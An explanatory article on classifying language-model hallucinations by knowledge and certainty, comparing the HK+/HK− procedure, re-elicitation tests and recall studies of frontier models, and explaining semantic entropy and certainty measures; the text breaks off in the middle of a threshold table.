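# Types of hallucination by certainty and knowledge: telling confident errors from uncertain ones

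## What the two axes are and the four types of error they define

When a large language model answers a factual question wrongly, researchers call the answer a hallucination, though they disagree about how much the word should cover. These wrong answers differ along two axes, knowledge and certainty. Knowledge is whether the model holds the right answer in its weights, the numbers set during training. Certainty is how strongly the model favours the wrong answer it gave. Combining the two axes gives four types of error, which can all look the same on the screen.

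### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the national animal of Greenland?" To use invented numbers, it might give "Polar" a probability of 0.6 and "Arctic" 0.25, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the answer begins "Polar". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in four begins "Arctic", after which the token "fox" may be close to certain. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large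 Language Models* (2026) explains that when a company does not release these probabilities, researchers have to estimate them by drawing many answers and counting how often each one appears.

These numbers all measure how likely text is to come next, not the probability that the answer is true. Likely text is often true because the training text is often true.

Parametric knowledge is the information a model carries in its weights, as opposed to information in the prompt, such as a retrieved document. Researchers cannot look it up in the weights, so they infer it from behaviour. If the model answers correctly when asked plainly, they conclude that it has the knowledge. A model can have the knowledge and still answer wrongly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered "polar bear" to the Greenland question under an ordinary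 prompt, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt opened with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

A single error rate doesn't show this. Suppose models A and B each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong. Model A never learned the 30 answers, and no rewording brings them out. Model B gives all 30 correctly when asked in plain words, and fails only because of the test's wording. Model A needs documents in its prompt or more training, while model B may need only a different prompt. Errors also differ in certainty. Asking the same question five times will expose an error if the model's answers vary, but not if it gives the same wrong answer each time.

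### The four types

Simhi and colleagues label a hallucination HK+ when the model has the relevant knowledge and HK− when it doesn't. HC+ and HC− stand for high and low certainty. The names in the table are theirs, but the examples are invented. All four examples use the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and the correct answer is Canberra.

| Type | Right answer in the weights? | Internal certainty | Invented example |
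|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty misalignment (HK+, HC+) | Yes | High | Gives Canberra in every plain test; under a chattier prompt, puts 95% on Sydney |
| Hesitation (HK+, HC−) | Yes | Low | Gives Canberra in every plain test; under a chattier prompt, splits 45% Sydney, 40% Canberra |
| Uninformed guess (HK−, HC+) | No | High | Never gives Canberra in any test; puts 95% on Sydney |
| Informed hedging (HK−, HC−) | No | Low | Never gives Canberra in any test; splits 35% Sydney, 30% Melbourne, 25% Perth |

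With greedy decoding the user reads "Sydney" every time.

Certainty misalignment worries Simhi and colleagues most, because people in fields like medicine and law often take certainty as a sign that an answer is reliable. In these errors the model is certain but wrong, even though it could have answered correctly. Hesitation looks more like a failure of retrieval, in which the right answer is only slightly less probable than the wrong one the model gives. An uninformed guess may be a falsehood the model memorised from its training text or something plausible it made up, and the scheme does not distinguish between the two.

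The name "informed hedging" fits poorly, because the model in that row lacks the information and its reply doesn't have to contain a hedge. "Uncertain guess" would be more accurate.

The paper's three examples of real errors are all errors despite knowledge (HK+), which covers only two of the four types. Besides the Arctic fox error, Gemma-2-9B changed "pentahedron" to "pentagon" for a solid with five flat faces, and Mistral-7B changed the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The paper does not label these errors by certainty, so each could be a certainty misalignment or a hesitation. Its experiments on certainty also focus mostly on HK+ errors, so it defines the two HK− types but gives little evidence about them.

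Each type labels one model's answer to one question under one prompt. Another model may know the capital, and the same model may get it right if the prompt is worded differently. Knowledge and certainty are also matters of degree. Researchers divide each in two, using a test for knowledge and a threshold for certainty, and a different dividing line would move some errors from one type to another. The scheme is based on short trivia questions and open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, so its proportions can't be taken as rates for the frontier systems of 2026.

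### Certainty in the model and doubt on the page

Internal certainty is how strongly the model's probabilities or repeated samples favour one answer, and a reader cannot see it from a single reply. Expressed uncertainty is doubt shown in the reply, such as "I am not sure" or a refusal to answer.

The model in the last row of the table has low internal certainty but expresses no doubt. Simhi and colleagues classify errors by internal certainty and count any answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination. When they tested knowledge, they capped answers at five tokens, which leaves little room for a hedge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by expressed certainty and count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model states it without doubt.

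### Older schemes compare the answer with a text

Earlier taxonomies had little to do with what happens inside the model. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. This led to the standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add something that nobody can verify from it.

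Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination by asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination. An answer that names the right author but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" is extrinsic, because the reference text doesn't include that date. The date may well be correct, in which case this hallucination is not a factual error. The example also treats a reference answer as the source, which is a broader use of the term than the older one, where the source was a document.

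A later division separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. Factuality errors conflict with the real world or have no basis in it. Alansari and Luqman give the examples of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia and another that says a Sarah Collins landed on Mars in 2022. Faithfulness errors depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or the answer's own logic, as when a model calculates 5+5x5 as 50.

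These labels are useful for describing an error in the output, but they are not enough to decide what to do about it. "Jeddah" is a factual contradiction whether the model can produce "Riyadh" on request or has never produced it, and whether it gave the wrong city a probability of 95% or 35%, so that one label covers all four types above. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues, is the closest forerunner that Simhi and colleagues name. It distinguished false answers from answers that do not match the model's own internal "beliefs".

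Liu and colleagues try to unify the older definitions. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues would have every evaluation specify a reference world that determines what is true, what part of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those rules.

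The proposal settles the Holmes case once someone has chosen the rules, but it doesn't address the two axes. It is a rule for deciding whether an answer is false. In another of its examples, a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The rule counts that answer as false whether or not the model's weights store Fosse's name. Knowledge and certainty matter afterwards, when someone wants to know why the model answered falsely and whether anything could have revealed the error.

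### The quarrel over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. A language model perceives nothing, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection that the model is indifferent to truth, so "misperceiving" is the wrong word for what it does. Others have complained that the metaphor makes software sound human. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) accept that the metaphor needs care but keep the word because, in their view, its wide use reflects a real phenomenon. They also consider it unhelpful to put errors with distinct mechanisms into one category.

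How broad the category has become is something Kim and colleagues tried to count. They collected every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, 91 papers in all, and sorted them by definition:

| What the authors mean by hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
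| Output unfaithful to a given text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Not all of the 32 papers in the second row act on their definition. In the paper-by-paper listing, only 15 even acknowledge that hallucination and uncertainty differ. Seven use signals of uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, which is odd if a hallucination is by definition a confident error. The other ten treat all wrong outputs alike. Some papers also draw conclusions about a model's knowledge without testing it. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues assessed on this question, 15% concluded that models need outside information to fix their errors. Most of those (11% of the 91) had never checked whether a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting would fix the errors.

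They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. 23 said hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. When asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it. The respondents answered before seeing the proposed taxonomy, which reduces the risk that it influenced them. But 24 volunteers is a small group, and the question about uncertainty covered both doubt expressed in the text and statistical estimates of doubt, so we can't tell which of the two they had in mind.

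The strict definition has a practical basis, since an unhedged error gives the reader no cue to check it. But the resulting count depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors they class as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Their labelling rule makes this worse because it labels each question rather than each reply. If no tested version of a question gets a right answer, one "I don't know" on any version removes the question from the hallucination count, even though a user who asked the original version may have seen an unhedged falsehood. For anyone who cares what the user saw, it seems safer to count all factual errors and record the hedging separately.

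### "Confabulation" means two different things

Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. The word now has two nearly opposite technical senses, and Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers that define them.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, under identical instructions. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception.

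Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an unhedged error that no rewording, change of instruction or change of decoding setting corrects. Consistent misconceptions are now a central case. If some variation does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A wrong answer to the Sotorasib question, the standard example of a confabulation in 2024, would be a semantic illusion under this 2026 definition, because another sample gives the correct answer.

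The two senses of "confabulation" overlap. A model that gives a different wrong date each time, and never the right one, confabulates under either definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in roughly this way, for arbitrary answers that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge.

In the 2024 sense, "confabulation" means an error made with low certainty, whatever the model knows, while in the 2026 sense it means an error made without the relevant knowledge, however certain the model is internally. A reader who sees that a detector "catches confabulations" therefore has to check which definition applies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, yet such errors count as confabulations under the 2026 definition.

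## How to test whether a model knows the answer

Researchers test whether a model knows an answer by asking it questions and counting right answers, but they disagree about how many right answers are enough to show knowledge. One team requires the right answer every time, while another accepts a single right answer in several hundred attempts. Largely for this reason, errors despite knowledge (HK+) appear to be a small minority of a model's mistakes in the first team's results and most of them in the second's.

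### Six answers to the same question

Simhi and colleagues test each model on about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 23,000 from Natural Questions, which come from people's web searches. They keep only questions with answers of at most five tokens. Each prompt contains three solved examples and then the question. The model answers six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the reference answer. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues had already used a similar mix of greedy and sampled answers to judge knowledge in 2024.

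If all six answers are right, the model knows the answer. If none is right, it doesn't, and the error is HK−. The researchers exclude questions with one to five right answers.

| Model | Question set | 6 of 6 right | 1 to 5 right | 0 of 6 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
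| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

The middle column is surprisingly small, and the low temperature may be part of the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 25%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the right answer to about 15%. The greedy answer is wrong, and all five samples would also miss on about 45% of such questions. Those questions would be labelled "unknown", even though sampling at temperature 1 would produce the right answer one time in four.

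The paper's own checks suggest that changing the test's settings rarely changes whether a model is labeled as knowing an answer. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Simhi and colleagues compared eight versions of the test, which varied the temperature (up to 1.5), the number of samples (five or ten), the answer length and the solved examples. Any two versions agreed on 92% to 94% of the labels on average. The exception was a prompt with no solved examples, which agreed with the others only about 80% of the time, so removing the examples changed the label for roughly one question in five.

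Exact matching can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The researchers checked 40 supposed hallucinations by hand and found that one was correct. That's reassuring, but with only 40 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be close to 10%.

### Turning a known answer into an error

So far the test has only found questions that the model can answer. To find HK+ errors, Simhi and colleagues ask the known questions again under other prompts and look for answers that turn wrong. They use four kinds of prompt:

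- **Truthful:** an instruction to be accurate and factual.
- **Persona:** a request in the voice of some character, such as a nervous user or an Australian.
- **Alice-Bob:** a story, with deliberate typos, about two students who only need to pass a test.
- **Realistic:** ordinary requests for help, or the kind of careful instruction that prompt-writing guides recommend.

The models now give wrong answers to 3.7% to 6.4% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7.1% to 13.9% of those from Natural Questions, depending on the model and prompt. None of these prompts contains false information about the question.

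The kind of prompt has little effect on how often a model fails on questions it knows. Gemma, for instance, fails on 3.7% of its known TriviaQA questions under the realistic prompts and on 4.2% under the Alice-Bob story, which the researchers wrote to encourage careless answers. But the kind of prompt does affect which questions the model fails on. The researchers measure the overlap between two sets of errors with the Jaccard index, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either set, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets. For the same model under two different kinds of prompt, the index is only 0.29 to 0.47.

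The knowledge test shows the model three solved examples, but the prompts that bring out the errors show only one. Some of the errors counted in these rates may therefore come from the missing examples and not from the added wording. This could matter quite a lot, since removing all the examples changed about a fifth of the labels in the earlier check. A test that kept the three examples and changed only the wording would isolate the effect of the wording.

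Errors overlap even less between models. On questions that two models both know, the Jaccard index of their HK+ errors is between 0.09 and 0.16. The paper describes the denominator as all the questions that neither model fails completely, but HK+ errors are too rare for that to produce these figures. Using the union of the two models' errors as the denominator does fit them. If two models each make 100 such errors, they share about 17 to 28 of them. The models' knowledge overlaps much more, at around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

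An overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 is higher than the 0.02 to 0.07 expected if each model's errors fell at random on the questions it knows, so some questions do seem to cause errors across models. Most of the errors are specific to one model, though, so a list of HK+ errors collected from Llama is a poor guide to Gemma's. Simhi and colleagues conclude that researchers have to build a new dataset for each model.

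### Steering as a check on the labels

How could anyone tell whether these labels reflect what is in the weights? Simhi and colleagues use steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer. The formula is:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the model's internal state on the current question, and E′ is the state after steering. F is the average state over examples the model answered correctly, H is the average over examples it answered wrongly, and α sets the steering strength. The difference F − H points from the typical state for a wrong answer towards the typical state for a right one. The researchers apply it at the 48 attention heads whose activations best separate right answers from wrong ones. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text.

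This works as a check because steering adds no facts about the question. The vector is an average over other questions and is the same whether the model is answering about Greenland's national animal or the Java Trench, so it can't contain the answer "polar bear". If the right answer appears after steering, it most likely came from the model's weights. If the labels are good, steering should therefore correct many HK+ errors and very few HK− errors.

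The researchers drew up to 1,000 examples of each type, calculated a separate vector for each type, and kept a fifth of the examples for testing. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of the HK− errors. It corrected a larger share of the HK+ errors for every model and every kind of prompt. The gap was widest for Gemma under the realistic prompts (21.2% against 4.7%) and narrowest for Llama under the Alice-Bob story (13.4% against 7.5%).

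The two groups therefore differ, but about 80% to 87% of the HK+ errors stayed wrong after steering. The model knew those answers, because it had already given each of them six times out of six. Steering apparently failed because a single average direction doesn't suit most individual errors. It is useful for comparing groups but nearly useless for deciding whether the model knows a particular answer, since a failed correction doesn't mean the knowledge is missing.

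Even the comparison between groups has another possible explanation. In an HK+ case, the right answer may be only slightly less likely than the wrong one, so almost any disturbance could make the model give the right answer. Steering would then correct more HK+ errors even if it had no effect specific to truth. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this. Of the 5% to 7% of HK− errors that steering corrected, some may be lucky guesses, and others may involve facts the model knows but the six-answer test missed. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, since earlier work found facts that a model encodes but consistently fails to produce.

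### The re-elicitation test

Conversely, Kim and colleagues start with a question the model has answered wrongly and look for any way of asking it that produces the right answer, without giving hints or changing the weights.

The original prompt for a question Q is c₀, and V(Q) is the set of all other conditions tested. If the model answers wrongly under c₀ but correctly under at least one condition in V(Q), the question is a semantic illusion. If it never answers correctly, the question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model expresses doubt at least once, and as a confabulation otherwise.

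V(Q) combines 30 paraphrases of the question with several instructions and five decoding settings. The basic version uses three instructions, each demanding only a short answer. The decoding settings are greedy decoding and four kinds of sampling, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7. This gives 450 conditions per question, compared with six answers in the HK+/HK− procedure. The questions come from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the two main models are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

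An obvious worry is that a paraphrase might give the answer away. Kim and colleagues used AI tools to write the paraphrases and checked them for hints. They also calculated how much each one changed the probability of the right answer:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

where A is the right answer, V the paraphrase and Q the original question. A value above zero means that the paraphrase made the right answer more likely. The values centre near zero, both for semantic illusions and for confabulations, so the paraphrases don't act as hints in general. This doesn't quite rule out hints in the few paraphrases that succeeded, since a handful of helpful wordings would barely move the centre.

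Adding more conditions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a right answer that has already appeared still counts. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the knowledge that a model can't reach. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so they recommend ten as the default. The kappa somewhat overstates the agreement, because the ten paraphrases are drawn from the same 30. Even when all 30 fail, a thirty-first wording might still succeed.

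When Llama sampled at a temperature of 0.7, it produced identical text only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

With ten paraphrases and the three basic instructions, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Adding the instruction that permits "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% but left semantic illusions almost unchanged at 64%. The semantic illusion share therefore depends less on the instructions, but it was measured on one mixture of questions from two datasets, and a harder mixture would probably give a different split.

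### Why the two tests give such different pictures

The "4% to 14%" in one paper and the "62%" in the other don't contradict each other, because they are percentages of different things.

| | HK+/HK− procedure | Re-elicitation test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question the model answers correctly | A question the model answers wrongly |
| What the researchers look for | A prompt that produces an error | A prompt that produces the right answer |
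| Right answers needed to count as knowledge | Six out of six, with the same wording | One, with any wording |
| Headline figure | 4% to 14% of known questions turn into errors | 62% of wrongly answered questions are recoverable |

Under the truthful prompts, Llama wrongly answered 5.3% of its 15,829 known TriviaQA questions, or about 840. If it also got all 7,356 unknown questions wrong, HK+ errors would make up about 10% of its errors. The same calculation gives about 5% on Natural Questions.

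The denominators explain part of the gap, but 10% is still far below 62%. Most of the remaining difference comes from how much evidence each test requires to conclude that the model knows the answer. If a model gets a question wrong in its original wording but right in 5 of 30 paraphrases, the re-elicitation test classifies the error as a semantic illusion and concludes that the model has the knowledge. The six-answer test uses the original wording, so the greedy answer is wrong and the question can't score six out of six. It is then classified as unknown or is one of the few questions that the researchers set aside.

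This exposes a weakness in the HK− label. Simhi and colleagues try many prompts on the questions a model knows, but they don't reword the ones it appears not to know. Their "unknown" questions probably include many that would count as semantic illusions. Nobody has measured how many, though it would be easy to do by running paraphrases of the 7,356 questions Llama failed.

The six-answer test is therefore better for collecting a clean set of errors despite knowledge, because very few of its HK+ labels can be flukes. It's a poor way to estimate how much a model doesn't know. The re-elicitation test labels more errors HK+, but more of those labels can be flukes.

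### Does one right answer show knowledge?

Kim and colleagues report that, for the median "recoverable" semantic illusion, 17% of paraphrases succeeded with Gemma and 13% with Llama, or about five and four out of 30. Both models therefore still get the typical recoverable question wrong more than 80% of the time.

A test that accepts one right answer as evidence of knowledge will let some lucky guesses through, and more of them the longer it runs. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer, but its guesses are right 5% of the time. If the guesses were independent, it would have a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. These figures are too high for real attempts, because a model tends to repeat itself. The rule that a confabulation can become a semantic illusion but never change back also makes the test more likely to count guesses as knowledge.

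Four or five right answers out of 30 are harder to attribute to luck, since a model that guesses correctly 5% of the time would get four or more only about 6% of the time. But if the answer is a continent, random guessing is right one time in seven, or about four times in 30. If the answer is an obscure composer's surname, a model is unlikely to give even one right answer without some trace of it in the weights. How strongly a score indicates knowledge therefore depends on the question, and the re-elicitation labels don't take this into account.

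Researchers could establish a baseline by running the same 30 paraphrases on facts newer than the model's training data, where any right answer has to be a guess, and measuring how often a "semantic illusion" still appears. They could also check whether the right answer appears more often than equally plausible wrong ones.

A user faced with a semantic illusion could reword the question 30 times, but would then have about 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones, with no way to tell which were right. If the wrong answers all agreed, a majority vote would favor the wrong answer. A single right answer shows that the model can produce it, but this falls short of knowing it in the usual sense.

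### Evidence from frontier models

Both of these procedures use small open models. The best evidence for larger ones comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. A model can fail either because it never stored the fact (the title's empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (the lost key).

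One benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each, and uses two separate standards. Under the first, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. For example, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money, cut off just before the bassist's name. A second version of the test ends the passage with a direct question instead. The model answers each version eight times, and it counts as encoding the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to at least one version are right.

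A model *knows* a fact if it can also answer four ordinary questions about it without the passage. Two questions follow the direction of the original text (who was the bassist?) and two reverse it (which band did he help to form?). More than half of the model's answers to each question must be correct.

Requiring a majority of correct answers makes it unlikely that a model passes by luck. A model that guesses correctly one time in seven would get five or more of eight answers right about 0.2% of the time. The passage could make guessing easier by narrowing the options, but Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that a reader could guess from the context.

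By this test, the strongest models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answer directly. When the models can "think" by writing intermediate text before they answer, the failures drop to 11% or 12%. In GPT-5.2, more than 70% of the remaining errors are failures of recall, and the share is higher in stronger models.

Size seems to help storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% in the smallest version (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). In the larger models, more of the errors were failures to recall encoded facts. This fits with the small-model results, since a model of 8 or 9 billion parameters plausibly has many real gaps. Estimates of missing knowledge from such models shouldn't be applied to much larger ones.

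Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. At least for these facts, errors about obscure subjects therefore seem to come mostly from failed recall. Researchers had usually attributed such errors to the model never having learned the facts.

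Reversing a question also makes recall harder. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes when the question follows the direction of the text and 74% when the question reverses it. But when the models only have to pick the right answer from four options, reverse questions are no harder, and nine of the 13 models score higher on them. The models apparently encode the link between the two names in both directions, even when they can't produce the name unaided.

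When they think before answering, thinking-trained models recall 40% to 65% of the facts that they encode but can't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they don't encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. Thinking could also just make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. To separate the two explanations, they distinguish *availability*, whether a right answer appears at all, from *robustness*, whether it appears consistently. A model that goes from no right answers out of eight to two has gained availability but is still unreliable.

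Thinking improved both availability and robustness in the models trained to think. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, it improved availability but reduced robustness. This is direct evidence against the single-right-answer standard, under which step-by-step reasoning would seem to give these models access to more knowledge even though it made them less dependable.

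Kim's team found that rephrasing could rescue most errors, while Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests comparing questions that stick closely to Wikipedia's wording with conversational versions. Both findings can be true because the 104 tests compare overall success rates. If one wording rescues 50 questions and loses 50 others, those tests show no difference, but the re-elicitation test counts the 50 rescued questions and ignores the lost ones.

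The 95% to 98% may not reflect what frontier models know in general. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, from a source that AI companies are likely to include in their training data. Models are less likely to have encoded a local clinic's opening hours or last week's court ruling. Their standard for knowing a fact is also demanding. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the failures involve only the reverse questions, so a user who asked in the usual direction would have got the right answer.

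The study also sorts errors by knowledge alone. When GPT-5 fails to recall a fact it encodes, the published profiles don't show whether it gave the same wrong name eight times or eight different ones, so readers can't tell whether the error was a certainty misalignment or a hesitation.

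## How a model's certainty is measured

Distinguishing a certainty misalignment from a hesitation requires measuring how strongly the model favoured its wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues use three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which captures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. All three measure internal certainty. Doubt expressed in the answer must be measured separately, because how much a model hedges may not match how certain it is internally.

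### The first token of the answer

Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely token at the point where the answer begins, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Under greedy decoding, the first two measures are:

First-token probability = p₁

Probability gap = p₁ − p₂

In the earlier Greenland example, "Polar" had an invented probability of 0.6 and "Arctic" 0.25, so the first-token probability is 0.6 and the gap between the top two tokens is 0.35. If "Arctic" rose to 0.38 at the expense of the less likely tokens, the first-token probability would stay at 0.6 but the gap would fall to 0.22. The gap therefore shows how close the second most likely token is to the first, which the first-token probability alone does not.

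Models often open with words like "The answer is", whose probabilities have little to do with the answer. Simhi and colleagues skip a list of such tokens and measure certainty at the first token of the answer.

Both measures take little compute because they need no extra samples, but they cover only one token. "Arctic" could continue as "Arctic fox" or "Arctic hare", so its probability includes both answers and can make the model look more certain of the fox than it is. The model can also look less certain than it is when one answer has several possible openings, such as "Polar bear" and "Ursus maritimus", because they split the answer's probability.

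High-certainty errors also tend to begin with shorter tokens than low-certainty ones, and Simhi and colleagues have no explanation for this. A short token can begin more words, so its probability may be higher partly because it combines the probabilities of those words. That can't be the whole reason, because the pattern also appears with semantic entropy, which compares whole answers.

### Semantic entropy

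Comparing whole answers raises a different problem, since a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Ordinary entropy treats these as three outcomes and comes to 0.94, although the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Semantic entropy merges the first two answers, which mean the same thing, and comes to 0.33.

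The calculation has three steps. First, the researchers sample several answers to the question. Next, a smaller language model compares the answers in pairs, together with the question, and groups two answers if each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues checked this step against 300 answers that they had labelled by hand, and it was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 96% on a second question set. Finally, they add up the probabilities within each group and calculate:

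SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The result is 0 when every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the answers spread more evenly over more meanings.

If token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each group as p(c). They found that this "discrete" version works about as well. It is also easy to calculate by hand. Suppose a model answers "What is the national animal of Greenland?" ten times, with these invented results:

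| Meaning | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Arctic fox | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Walrus | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten samples with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30.

Suppose another model answers "Arctic fox" ten times out of ten. Its answers form one group with a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. This model looks perfectly certain, but its answer is wrong. The first model's most common answer is right, although that model looks uncertain.

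Entropy also describes the whole set of samples rather than any one answer, so the first model's score is 0.90 whether the user received "polar bear" or "walrus". With only ten samples, the score also depends partly on chance. A model that answers "Arctic fox" 90% of the time will give that answer all ten times in about 35% of runs.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers on 30 combinations of open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and ordinary entropy 0.69. The test included consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't catch, so it probably does better on arbitrary errors alone.

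The grouping step can also separate answers that agree. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in others. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain. If the answer were wrong, the same mistake could make a certainty misalignment look like a hesitation.

### Two formulas with one name

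Simhi and colleagues print a different formula for semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues had given as a way to estimate it from samples:

SE ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ log p(c)

|C| is the number of groups. This formula takes a plain average of −log p over the groups, so a meaning that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared six times. In the Greenland example, the three values are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, and their average is 1.34 instead of 0.90. Averaging over the ten samples instead of the three groups would bring back 0.90.

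The two formulas can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model's samples split nine to one between two animals and another's split five to five. The weighted formula gives 0.33 and 0.69, which correctly ranks the second model as less certain. The printed formula gives 1.20 and 0.69, which makes the first model look less certain.

Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, but the formula printed by Simhi and colleagues does not. It isn't clear that this affected the results, because Simhi and colleagues followed published semantic entropy code for their sampling, and the calculation they ran may not match the printed formula. If they did use the unweighted version to label errors, a single stray sample could have moved some errors from certain to uncertain, and the first-token measures would be safer to rely on.

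### Where "certain" begins

All three measures give a score on a continuous scale, so sorting errors into types requires a threshold. Simhi and colleagues choose the threshold T* that minimises the total of two counts:

T* = the value of t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

This rule assumes that correct answers are usually the more certain ones. The result depends on how many answers of each kind go into the calculation. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 1,000 correct ones to questions it knows, and there are only two thresholds to choose from:

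| Threshold | Wrong answers above it | Correct answers below it | Total using all 1,100 | Total using 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
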